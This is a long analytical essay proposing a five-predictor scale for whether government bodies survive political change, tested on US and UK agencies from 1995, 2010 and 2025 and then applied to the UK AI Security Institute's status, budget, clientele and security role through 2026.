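*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs that several audiences hold about it, including beliefs about its mission. An agency can therefore do excellent work and still have a poor reputation, or scientists can trust it while the governing party dislikes it.

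Carpenter's best-known example is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture. Pinchot wanted his bureau to take over the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior. The Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, opposed him and in 1903 denounced the bureau as a fraud. Pinchot publicised the bureau's achievements and used his scientific contacts to convince much of the press that nobody else had its expertise. He also won over ranchers, conservation groups, women's clubs and a national business association. In 1905 Congress approved the transfer, with support from committee members who had voted with Cannon two years earlier. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the new law did not mention.

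Carpenter concludes from this and similar cases that an agency gains independence when it offers something politicians can't easily get elsewhere and has supporters from different parties, classes and interests, not just from one party or industry.

The Department of the Interior shows why reputation and clientele need separate ratings. It paid pensions to Civil War veterans and had beneficiaries in every state. But on pensions it did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted, and it lost control of the forests to Pinchot. Carpenter calls it perhaps the weakest agency in American government before the 1930s. It lost work and influence because of its poor reputation, but it still exists.

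The main problem with using Carpenter's research to predict survival is that he set out to explain autonomy, by which he means that politicians let an agency act as it wishes even when they would prefer something else. Politicians who dare not overrule an agency would probably hesitate to close it too, but he did not measure this.

Carpenter's claim that the Post Office designed major reforms itself and won support for them through its reputation also has critics. According to adambrown.info's *carpenter state building through reputation building*, a set of reading notes, the political scientist Samuel Kernell argued that Congress wanted small local post offices closed and let the department take the blame. Carpenter published a reply to Kernell in 2001. The disagreement matters for survival because an agency may look powerful only while politicians agree with it, and it would lose that strength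 if they changed their minds.

Carpenter says strong reputations rest on real ability, but James and colleagues found that meeting official targets did not protect British agencies. Both can be right, because the public takes little notice of official targets. The British government's 2010 review also did not judge bodies by their results. To survive, a body had to do precise technical work, distribute public money impartially or establish facts independently of politicians. O'Leary reports that a parliamentary committee found that even these tests were applied inconsistently.

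When a failure becomes public, people may still disagree about what it means. Lewis describes a scandal at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender whose loans Congress investigated in 1950 and 1951. Both parties concluded that outsiders had influenced the loans, but Democrats mostly wanted a single administrator and stricter lending rules, while Republicans said the lender was part of a Democratic "influence racket" and should close. The same facts hurt an agency more with people who already distrust it, so an AI institute gets the top rating for reputation only if it has respect across parties.

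### The scale

Each institute receives a rating from 0 to 3 on each predictor. Higher ratings mean more protection.

| Predictor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Internal or ministerial decision | Formal executive order or decree | A statute names the body or its tasks, but the executive decides whether to keep it | A statute requires it |
| Budget | The host body's general funds | A named yearly sum | A multi-year settlement | Fees or levies |
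| Clientele | None | Sympathetic users | Organised groups publicly ask the government to keep or fund it | Clients legally need it |
| Security mission | None | In name only | Formal joint work with security agencies | A legal duty, or a place in the security services |
| Reputation | Seen as partisan or failing | Little known | Respected by specialists | Respected across parties |

The founding instrument score also counts later codification in law, although Lewis's evidence covers only how agencies began. The distinction between levels 2 and 3 is based on a legal argument, without a statistical test. The argument is that if a statute lets a minister decide whether an institute continues, the minister can close it without going back to the legislature.

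The evidence partly contradicts the step from 0 to 1, so a one-point lead that comes only from a formal decree means little. In the American data, agencies created by a department's own order lasted somewhat longer than those created by a president's executive order. The scale ranks executive orders higher because level 0 also covers small internal units, which are easier to dissolve and mostly missing from the American samples.

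The top budget level has the most support, from James and colleagues' result on financial independence. The lower levels rest on the reasoning that a multi-year settlement gives a finance ministry fewer chances to stop the money, and that a named sum makes a cut easier for outsiders to notice.

Reputation is the hardest predictor to rate because one score has to combine the opinions of several audiences. Specialists might respect an institute that a major party considers partisan, and a single number can't show both opinions.

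### Why political turnover is not in the total

The five predictors describe how well an institute can withstand an attempt to close it. Political turnover, meaning a new party, leader or minister, makes such an attempt more likely. Boin and colleagues similarly distinguish the features that make an organisation vulnerable from the political changes that give its opponents an opportunity.

Adding the two together would be misleading. Every institute in a country would lose points after an election, even if the institutes themselves had not changed. A strong institute under a hostile government could also get the same total as a weak one under a friendly government, although they would need different kinds of help.

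The 2010 British review illustrates this difference. The new government examined 901 public bodies, including large groups of local committees and drainage boards. O'Leary found that the odds of survival were nearly five times lower for panels giving ministers expert advice than for other bodies, though the gap in ordinary probabilities is smaller. Whether Labour or the Conservatives had created a body made no significant difference. All the bodies faced the same shock, and the outcome depended more on the type of body. O'Leary studied the government's decisions, not whether the closures later took place, and he counted most mergers as survival.

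A change of party is only one kind of shock. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83% did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Some were relief agencies, which lost their purpose once the worst poverty and unemployment had passed. An institute with a low score is therefore at risk even while the party that created it remains in power.

### Two ways to add up the ratings

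The simplest total gives every predictor equal weight:

equal total = founding instrument + budget + clientele + security mission + reputation

The maximum is 15. A second total doubles the founding instrument and halves the budget:

weighted total = (2 × founding instrument) + (½ × budget) + clientele + security mission + reputation

Its maximum is 6 + 1.5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16.5, so percentages are the easiest way to compare the two.

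The founding instrument counts double because creation by statute roughly halved the hazard of termination in Lewis's data, and the result held up in several versions of his model. The New Deal study by Boin and colleagues gives less support, as they found no statistically significant effect of creation by law. Their estimates point in the same direction as Lewis's, implying that bodies created by law ended at about 0.7 times the rate of those created by executive or departmental order. But only eight of the 63 bodies were created by such orders, so the figure is very uncertain.

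Budget gets half weight because Lewis found no reliable benefit from having a separate budget line or a larger first budget. This reason is weaker than it looks, because Lewis measured size, whereas the scale measures how secure the money is and who controls it. The British finding on financial independence, and the lower hazard for American agencies that bypass White House budget review, suggest that control over money matters. The weighted total may therefore underrate an institute that has its own fee income.

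Clientele, security mission and reputation keep their ordinary weight in both totals. No study offers a number that would justify raising or lowering them.

Equal weights also favour legislation more than they appear to. If a legislature creates a regulator, lets it charge a levy and requires companies to obtain its approval, that one law earns three points each for founding instrument, budget and clientele, or nine of the fifteen available. Some of this is reasonable, since a government would have to undo several arrangements to close the regulator, but it means the five predictors are not independent evidence.

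An invented institute shows how the scoring works.

| Predictor | Facts | Rating | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | The science minister set it up without a formal order | 0 | 0 |
| Budget | It has a three-year settlement | 2 | 1 |
| Clientele | Several ministries use its reports, but nobody has campaigned for it | 1 | 1 |
| Security mission | It tests models with the national cyber agency under a written agreement | 2 | 2 |
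| Reputation | Researchers cite its tests, but few politicians know about it | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 out of 15 (47%) | 6 out of 16.5 (36%) |

The equal total puts the institute near the middle. The weighted total is less favourable because the minister could close the institute as easily as a predecessor opened it. If parliament passed a statute requiring the institute to exist, the totals would rise to 10 out of 15 (67%) and 12 out of 16.5 (73%). If the statute only listed the institute's tasks and let the minister decide whether to keep the institute, the totals would be 9 (60%) and 10 (61%).

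### Does adding ranks give false precision?

There are two fair statistical objections to adding the ratings. The ratings are ranks, so level 2 means more protection than level 1, but nobody knows how much more, or whether the step from 2 to 3 is the same size. Adding them means treating all these steps as equal. It also means assuming that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, so that an institute can offset a missing statute with a good reputation and a security agreement. That may be true only when a minister worries about criticism.

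The objection is right that a score of 10 does not mean twice the protection of a score of 5, and that no formula can turn a score into a chance of closure. Multiplying hazard ratios would be worse, because three of the predictors have no hazard ratio, even though it would look more scientific.

Rating each predictor separately shows how the evidence was weighed, which an overall impression of each institute would not. A critic can then change one rating and see how the ranking changes. The separate ratings also give more information than the total. Two institutes might both score 7, one with a statute but little else in its favor, the other with wide support but no legal protection.

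Comparing the two totals partly checks whether a ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a second invented institute has a statute that lists its tasks but lets the minister close it. It draws its money from its host's general funds, has some sympathetic users, does security work in name only and is respected by specialists. Its ratings are 2, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Its equal total is 6, one point below the first institute's, but its weighted total is 8, two points above. The order depends entirely on the weights, so the evidence does not show which institute is safer.

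Even when both totals agree, the ranking could be wrong. O'Leary's statistical model used a body's age, its type and the party in power when it was created, and explained only 15% to 20.5% of the variation in outcomes. It classified 70.7% of cases correctly, compared with 62.6% without that information. Fixed weights also miss effects that change with age. In the New Deal data, bodies with no other organisation above them faced more risk than others at first and less after about five and a half years. A host body might therefore protect a young AI institute but later put it at a disadvantage, and neither total would reflect the change.

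Greasley and Hanretty's two researchers agreed on 76% of their classifications. For a rough estimate of the effect of rating errors, suppose each rating here is right 76% of the time and otherwise one point too high or too low, with equal probability. The variance of one rating is then 0.24. Two totals contain ten ratings, so if the true totals are equal, the variance of the difference between them is 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. The standard deviation is about 1.5 points, so a gap would have to reach about three points before rating errors became an unlikely explanation. For the weighted total, the gap would have to reach nearly four points. On either total, a lead of one or two points should count as a tie.

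## Testing the score on agencies whose fate is known

The scale can be tested on public bodies that governments have already closed or spared, as long as each rating uses only what people could have known before the decision. The seven bodies below come from the American budget cuts of 1995, the British review of 2010 and the dismantling of American agencies in 2025.

### Three science agencies in 1995

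In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress, while Bill Clinton, a Democrat, remained president. Republican staff on the House budget committee had listed 71 federal programmes that Congress could cut to help pay for the party's promises, according to *Watching Government Future Cloudy for USGS, BOM* (Crow, 1995). The list included two research agencies in the Department of the Interior, the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Mines. The party also wanted to abolish a third, the National Biological Service. The three agencies together cost about $1 billion a year, according to *Babbitt Assails GOP’s Plan to Cut 3 Agencies* (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

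The National Biological Service was the easiest target. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt created it in 1993 by combining research staff from seven agencies. Conservatives from western states suspected that its wildlife surveys would lead to new controls on private land, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). It earns one point for having its own budget line and one for having some sympathetic users, such as the National Park Service. It had no security work, and its opponents saw it as political, so its total is 2 out of 15.

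The service's founding instrument is better rated 0, although a literal reading of the scale could raise the total to 4. The scale gives two points if a statute names a body "or its tasks", and *Appropriations for FY1996* (Greenwood, 1996) notes that about 21 statutes authorised the service's various tasks, though no single law authorised the service itself. But those statutes gave the tasks to the Interior Secretary, who could assign them to anyone, so they protected the research but not the service. The same reading should apply to any AI institute that carries out duties the law gives to its minister.

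Congress merged the service into the Geological Survey. Almost 1,600 staff moved on 1 October 1996, according to Fenn's *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay*. The opposition continued after the move. Greenwood reports that the new law gave the biologists $35 million less than the president had requested and barred them from surveying private property without the owner's written permission.

The other two agencies are a better test because they looked similar. Congress created both by statute, the Geological Survey in 1879 and the Bureau of Mines in 1910, and voted each a named sum every year. Specialists respected both. Both had also supplied information on minerals needed for war, which earns two points for security on a generous reading of "formal joint work". The Bureau of Mines still closed, with the loss of 1,200 jobs and almost $100 million of programmes, according to the U.S. Department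 of the Interior. The Geological Survey survived and took over the Bureau's work on minerals information.

The most likely explanation for the Geological Survey's survival is its clientele. In February 1995 Babbitt went to Caltech, in earthquake country, and urged Californians to flood Congress with letters supporting the Survey. Gordon Eaton, then its director, later wrote that it survived because its users asked Congress to keep it. The National Research Council's *Future Roles and Opportunities for the U.S. Geological Survey* (2001) repeats his explanation. It also reports that by 1999 the Survey was earning about $300 million a year from contracts with other federal, state and local bodies, on top of about $800 million from Congress. If those contracts were similarly large in 1995, many governments had a practical reason to defend the Survey. The scale doesn't count contract income, which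 may be a mistake.

On this evidence the Survey gets 2 for clientele and the Bureau of Mines gets 1, so their totals are 10 and 9, which counts as a tie under the three-point rule for rating errors. Even the one-point gap may partly reflect hindsight, because writers look harder for the supporters of an agency that survived than for those of one that closed. In January 1995, before the campaign, a careful scorer might have given both agencies the same total.

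The scale also did not measure the administration's support for the Bureau. An agency can lack senior defenders even when it has a statute, a long record and a friendly party in the White House. Clinton had asked for $19.9 million less for the Bureau than it received the year before, and the House Appropriations Committee cited what it saw as weak support from the administration as a reason to close it. The Senate committee wanted to fund the Bureau at the level Clinton had requested, but the final agreement provided $64 million to shut it down.

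Security work did not save the Bureau either. The National Research Council notes that Congress strongly supported the Geological Survey during wars and the early Cold War, but questioned its relevance more at other times. By 1995 the Soviet Union had been gone for four years. The security mission rating should therefore depend on how urgent the threat seems now, as well as on formal agreements.

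### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment resembled an AI institute more closely than the Interior agencies did. It was a small technical body that advised politicians but did not regulate. Congress created it in 1972 because members felt that government departments had far more scientific expertise than they did. It was meant to inform Congress early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies.

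Congress designed the office to avoid party bias. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and appointed a director for a term of up to six years. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The office produced about 750 reports and other papers over more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported that the office had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees in early 1995.

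Its critics had several complaints:

- **Duplication.** Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, argued that Congress's auditors and its research service could do the same work. He also said that the office had done a good job.
- **Slowness.** Some studies took 18 months or more, so they could arrive after Congress had voted.
- **Bias.** The office had questioned whether Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would work. In 1988 the Republican senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject distorted. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had praised the office's independence in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield.

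Supporters replied that the other bodies did different jobs. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that the auditors were not scientists and that the research service was already busy answering members' requests. The House voted to move the office's functions to the research service with $15 million, but the Senate Appropriations Committee thought this would damage the service. A Senate attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, and House and Senate negotiators then agreed to close it, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

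The Office of Technology Assessment gets 3 for its statute and 1 for its yearly budget. It gets 1 for clientele because its clients, mainly congressional committees, liked its reports but could manage without them. A newspaper article reproduced in the office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* described it as widely praised but little known to the public. It studied defence technology but did no joint work for security agencies, so it gets 0 on that measure. It gets 2 for reputation because specialists respected it, although someone who asked only Republicans might have given it 0. The total is 7 out of 15, or 5 with the lower reputation score.

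The weighted total, 9.5 out of 16.5 (58%), is more misleading because it doubles the points for the statute, which did nothing to stop the closure. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the statute, so the office still exists on paper.

This exposes a weakness in the usual argument for statutes, that a legislature must pass a new law to undo an old one. Congress passes spending laws every year, and any of them can close an agency that depends on annual funding. Such a closure is hard for a president to veto, as Babbitt predicted in his speech, because it is one small item in a very large bill. Clinton vetoed the Interior spending bill in December 1995, mainly over programmes for Native Americans, logging in Alaska and endangered species, but the science agencies' closures still went ahead. A statute protects an agency much better if its funding doesn't need a new vote each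 year, so the two ratings should be read together.

Congress's auditors later resumed some of the office's work. Congress asked them to try a technology assessment in 2002, and they had produced 16 by 2019, when they set up a science office with plans for 140 analysts. By then the original staff had long since dispersed. That year the House also tried to revive the old office with $6 million, but the final budget didn't include the money.

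### The British review and the Food Standards Agency

The British review of 2010 is less useful for testing individual scores, because the scale already draws on O'Leary's study of the same decisions. A typical panel of experts advising a minister would have scored about 3, with one point for sympathetic users and two for the respect of specialists. That fits O'Leary's finding that such panels had much lower odds of survival, but because of the overlap it is only weak evidence for the scale.

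The scale leaves out media attention, which Anthony Bertelli and Andrew Sinclair examined in their study of the coalition government's decisions on about 400 agencies. In their summary for the Midwest Political Science Association, they argue that decisions became less systematic as an agency received more media attention. Ministers normally learn from civil servants what an agency does and how well it does it. When the agency is often in the newspapers, they also learn about it from the press, which can disrupt the usual process. A government may also care more about an agency that its own supporters or undecided voters have heard of.

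James and colleagues linked media attention to more closures, but Bertelli and Sinclair claim that it makes an agency's fate harder to predict in either direction. If Bertelli and Sinclair are right, the scale should work best for obscure agencies and worst for famous ones. A public dispute about an AI institute would then make its score less reliable while making people want to consult it.

The Food Standards Agency was already well known in 2010. Parliament had created it by statute in 1999, after the crisis over "mad cow disease" damaged public trust in the agriculture ministry. It had a multi-year budget and charged slaughterhouses for inspections they legally needed to operate. Food scientists and consumer groups respected it, while parts of the food industry disliked its campaign for traffic-light labels on packaging. It scores 3 for statute, 2 for budget, 3 for clientele, 0 for security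 and 2 for reputation, for a total of 10 out of 15.

The agency scored as well protected, and it did survive. But ministers moved its work on nutrition in England to the health department and most of its labelling work to the environment department. The score did not reveal this risk because the scale rates a body as a whole. Slaughterhouses needed the inspections, but no business needed the agency in particular to write labelling policy. That difference probably helps explain which work stayed, although the government also wanted ministers to control policy directly. Rating each main task separately for clientele would have shown that labelling was easier to remove.

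### The American closures of 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration began to dismantle federal agencies without first asking Congress to change the law. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis, 2026) describes the legal theory behind this. Its supporters believe that the Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch, so many laws limiting that control are invalid. About 200,000 federal workers left in the first eight months, while the border and immigration agencies hired more staff.

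The clearest closure was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. More than 90% of its staff left, and the State Department took over its remaining programmes. On the evidence available in December 2024, USAID would have scored well. A statute required it to exist, and Congress funded it every year. Charities and contractors lobbied publicly for its budget. It worked with the military in conflict zones, and aid specialists respected it. Those facts give ratings of 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The total is 10, the same as the Geological Survey's, and it badly overestimated USAID's chances of survival.

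The US Agency for Global Media, which runs the broadcaster Voice of America, shows the opposite error. It had a statute and a yearly budget, but its audience was abroad and could not vote. Trump had attacked Voice of America during his first term, so the agency had a poor reputation with the new government. It scores only 5. In March 2025 Trump ordered the agency and several others to eliminate everything the law did not require and reduce the rest to the legal minimum, but the agency survived.

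The courts were part of the reason. *The D.C. Circuit Has Quietly Set the Rules for Dismantling Government* (Anderson, 2025) describes the cases as of June 2025. A federal judge had ordered the government to restore the agency's staff, the grants Congress had approved for its partner broadcasters, and Voice of America's programmes. The government appealed over the staff and grants but not the programmes, saying it intended to do the minimum the law required.

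The appeals court kept the order on grants in force while the case continued. It suspended the order on staff, because employment disputes normally go to a specialised board, and the government dismissed 600 contractors. But most of the judges indicated that a court could still block layoffs that would leave an agency unable to carry out its legal duties. In a similar case, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was allowed to dismiss only staff it had individually judged unnecessary. Within days it sent notices to most of its workforce, and the courts stopped the layoffs while they investigated.

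These rulings were preliminary, and Anderson warned that the Supreme Court might take a different view. They suggest that a statute is easier to enforce when it gives an agency specific duties, such as providing reliable news or answering consumer complaints, because a judge can check whether the agency performs them. A law that only says an agency exists is harder to enforce when the government has moved the agency's work elsewhere, but both kinds of law score three points on the scale.

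Congress mostly refused to endorse the cuts. The president's budget for 2026 proposed 57% less for the National Science Foundation and 37% less for the National Park Service. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* reported that the bills in Congress largely rejected such reductions, cutting the parks by only 2%. Congress also gave the Agency for Global Media $653 million, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure*. This differed from 1995, when Congress withdrew the money over the objections of the president's party. In 2025 the president removed staff even as Congress kept providing money, so a secure budget did not guarantee that an agency could do its work.

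In an early analysis, the political scientist Adam Bonica compared the agencies that had layoffs in early 2025 with those that did not. Agencies perceived as more liberal were significantly more likely to have layoffs, and this was by far the strongest predictor. An agency's size made no significant difference, and its budget made only a modest one. Moynihan's *Trump and Musk are building a new spoils system* quotes the analysis. Bonica measured layoffs in the first weeks, not closures. Still, his result suggests that the scale should give more weight to an agency's reputation with the party in power, at least when a new government sets out to cut agencies it distrusts.

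This does not necessarily conflict with Greasley and Hanretty's result on policy distance from an agency's founders. Bonica measured what people thought of the agency itself, and an agency founded by one party can gain a reputation for favouring the other.

### Does a statute still halve the risk?

Lewis's earlier study, which covered 1946 to 1997, found that statutory creation roughly halved the hazard of termination. His 2026 article helps explain why this effect may be weaker now. Earlier presidents avoided plainly illegal actions partly because they feared losing in court and angering members of Congress whose votes they needed. In Lewis's view, Trump gains from any outcome: a friendly judge may approve the action, the case may drag on until it no longer matters, or he may lose and tell his supporters that he is fighting a corrupt system. Some of the protection Lewis measured therefore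 came from presidents' caution, which a statute cannot guarantee.

USAID's closure is stronger evidence against the scale than against Lewis's model. President Kennedy created the agency by executive order in 1961, and Congress wrote it into law only in 1998. Lewis's model would therefore have classed it as an agency without a statute, while the scale gives full credit for a statute passed later.

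A rise in closures would not by itself show that statutes had stopped protecting agencies. Lewis's figures imply that about 5.2% of agencies without a statute ended each year, compared with 2.5% of those with one. If a hostile president made every closure four times as likely, the rates would be 20.8% and 10%, so a statute would still halve the risk. If the president instead added ten percentage points to every agency's risk, the rates would be 15.2% and 12.5%. The hazard ratio would rise from 0.48 to 0.82, and statutory agencies would lose most of their relative advantage.

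Telling these possibilities apart requires a count of all the agencies at risk in 2025, not just the well-known ones that were cut, but also the small non-statutory ones whose closure few people noticed. The wording of the March 2025 order suggests that a statute still made some difference. The order called for eliminating the parts of an agency that had no statutory basis, while the other parts could keep a minimum, which may be very small.

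Other legal protections have weakened. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without the specific cause the law required, as The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) explains. Lewis had found that agencies whose leaders served fixed terms lasted longer, but a fixed term gives little protection if the president can end it early. The ruling did not give presidents a general power to close agencies.

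The founding instrument should therefore stay in the score, but doubling its weight is hard to defend for American bodies under a president who disputes Congress's power to protect them, so the equal-weight total is the safer guide for those bodies. The 2025 closures are much weaker evidence about Britain, Japan or Korea, where different constitutional rules apply.

### How the seven cases scored

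Pairing each of the three survivors with each of the four bodies that ended gives twelve pairs. On the equal total, the survivor scores higher in seven pairs, lower in three and the same in two. Without the Agency for Global Media, the survivor scores higher in six pairs, the same in two and lower in none. The result depends too heavily on one case for the test to measure the score's accuracy.

The cases were also chosen because they are well known. This probably makes the scale look worse, since people tend to remember closures that surprised them more than closures they expected. Hindsight probably makes it look better, because anyone rating these agencies today knows what happened to them. A fair test would take a random sample of agencies, including obscure ones, and give the evidence to raters who did not know the outcomes.

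| Body | Founding instrument | Budget | Clientele | Security mission | Reputation | Equal total (of 15) | Weighted total (of 16.5) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geological Survey, 1995 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 12.5 | Survived and gained work |
| Bureau of Mines, 1995 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 11.5 | Abolished |
| National Biological Service, 1995 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | Merged into the Geological Survey |
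| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9.5 | Closed, with its statute still in force |
| Food Standards Agency, 2010 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | Survived but lost work |
| USAID, 2025 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 12.5 | Dismantled by executive action |
| Agency for Global Media, 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | Survived into 2026 after staff cuts |

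## The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to study the most advanced AI models, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Critics said the institute might slow innovation or repeat work that companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

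Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By April 2026 his successor, Liz Kendall, was telling reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's tests of Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

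A bigger upheaval came in July 2026, when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister and Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced him. Kyle and Kendall both left the government, according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham keeps Mahmood and Nandy as Narayan joins cabinet*, and John Healey became Chancellor, the minister in charge of tax and spending. Burnham also abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes*.

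Louise Haigh is the senior minister at the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, speaks for the institute in public. According to the government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), he splits his job between the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department, and he attends Cabinet. Narayan was already minister for AI and online safety under Starmer, so the institute had more continuity than the change of prime minister suggests.

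### Did the institute end in 2025 or 2026?

The institute survived its February 2025 renaming under both definitions of termination. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it is abolished outright or if its name, location and function all change, and only the institute's name clearly changed. Greasley and Hanretty's definition is wider, but it does not cover a change of name alone.

The renaming shifted the institute's emphasis but did not end the institute. Kyle said that its work would not change, and it kept studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. The best argument for counting the renaming as an ending is that some outsiders had reason to reconsider the institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it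 would open a team on criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Someone who had hoped for government research on biased AI systems would have looked elsewhere.

The July 2026 move changed the institute's location but not its name or work, so the institute survived under Lewis's rule. The outcome under Greasley and Hanretty's rule is less clear because that rule covers some reorganisations, but AI companies dealt with the same institute before and after the move.

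Ministers therefore changed two of Lewis's three features within 18 months. If a later government also replaced model testing with other work, a researcher comparing the 2024 institute with the new one would record a termination under Lewis's rule, even though no single decision had closed the institute.

DSIT ended when Burnham divided its work among several departments. Sunak's government had created both DSIT and the institute in 2023, and only the institute survived the change of prime minister.

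### Founding instrument: no law of its own

The institute scores 0 because it has never had a statute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025 as a DSIT directorate, which is an ordinary division of a ministry. Burnham could therefore move it, and a later prime minister could dissolve it, without asking Parliament.

Several proposals on AI were before Parliament in autumn 2026, but the main ones, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes them, would not require the institute to exist. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can cause serious damage to national security by overriding or evading human authorities. Members of the House of Lords proposed adding a "kill switch" to the government's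 cybersecurity bill, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected that idea.

A law on testing is a more likely route. Narayan said in August 2026 that the government would consider making companies submit models for testing before release if that proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Such a law could protect the institute by naming it as the tester and by giving companies a legal need for its work. But Parliament could just as easily give the job to a new regulator, which might then take over the institute's staff and purpose.

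### Budget: several years of money, with an end date

The June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million. It set departments' day-to-day budgets up to March 2029 and their capital budgets, for things like buildings and computers, up to March 2030. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. At that rate, £240 million would last about 3.6 years, which fits the review period.

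Healey then announced another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years this covers, but it lists the new money for a separate AI Economics Institute as covering three. If the £120 million also covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and brings the annual total to about £106 million. If it covers five, it adds £24 million a year.

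The institute scores 2 for a multi-year settlement. The uncertainty about years does not change the score, because the scale rates how secure the money is, not the amount.

The settlement has two weaknesses. It is a decision by ministers, so a Chancellor who needs savings can reopen it. The £240 million was part of a £2 billion allocation to DSIT for the government's AI plan. DSIT no longer exists, so the institute depends on a different department to defend its share in the next funding negotiations.

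### Clientele: many users, none with a legal need

TechUK, the trade association for British technology companies, asked in its pre-Budget submission for more money for the institute. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million a win and described the institute as one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI. The public request earns the institute a 2.

This support is modest, however. The request was one item on a list that also covered computer chips, procurement and tax credits for open-source AI. Asking for more money takes a trade association very little effort when the government is already generous. Nobody has yet had to fight a plan to close the institute, so it is hard to know whether techUK's members would put political effort into opposing one.

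The AI companies have a more practical interest in the institute. Its specialists try to break a model's safeguards and tell the developer how they did it, and the developer then tries to fix the weakness. Companies get expert testing and can point to a tester with no commercial stake in the result. But they take part under voluntary agreements, and none needs the institute's approval to release a model, so they could continue doing business if it closed.

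Its other users are inside the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in 2026 that the institute contributes to regulators' work and appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. Prime Minister Burnham now uses its work too. In late November 2026 he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He based this partly on a briefing letter from the institute, which he asked it to publish, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

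### The institute depends on models it does not control

The score does not account for the institute's dependence on American companies, a problem that has little to do with British politics. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so the institute needs American companies to let it test their models, and the American government can influence those companies.

Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior American official. The institute said in a letter that month that Anthropic had told it only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at its release.

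The British government spent several weeks talking to the companies and the US government. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models or claim that the problem was solved. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

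The institute would stay open if it lost early access to new models, because it could still study older models, models that anyone can download, and methods of testing. But early access is a large part of what it offers ministers, who would find it harder to justify its budget if they learned about a new model's dangers at the same time as the public. The institute could then survive for years while its main work shrank.

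### Security mission: joint work, without a place in the security services

The institute worked on security before 2025, but the new name put that work at the centre of its public identity. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He added that its staff were scientists and did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination.

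That choice may help the institute survive. Parties disagree sharply about whether governments should police speech or bias, but they hardly disagree about stopping terrorists from getting help with biological weapons. Kyle dropped the divisive subjects, which gave a future right-wing government fewer reasons to object to the institute, though it is not known whether he intended this.

The institute does the security work its name implies. It draws on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, and assesses risks with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office on matters such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Some of its staff came from intelligence agencies. Transformer reported that its interim director, who took the post in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ,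 the communications intelligence agency.

The institute scores 2 for its formal joint work with security agencies. A 3 would require a legal duty or a place inside the security services, and the institute has neither.

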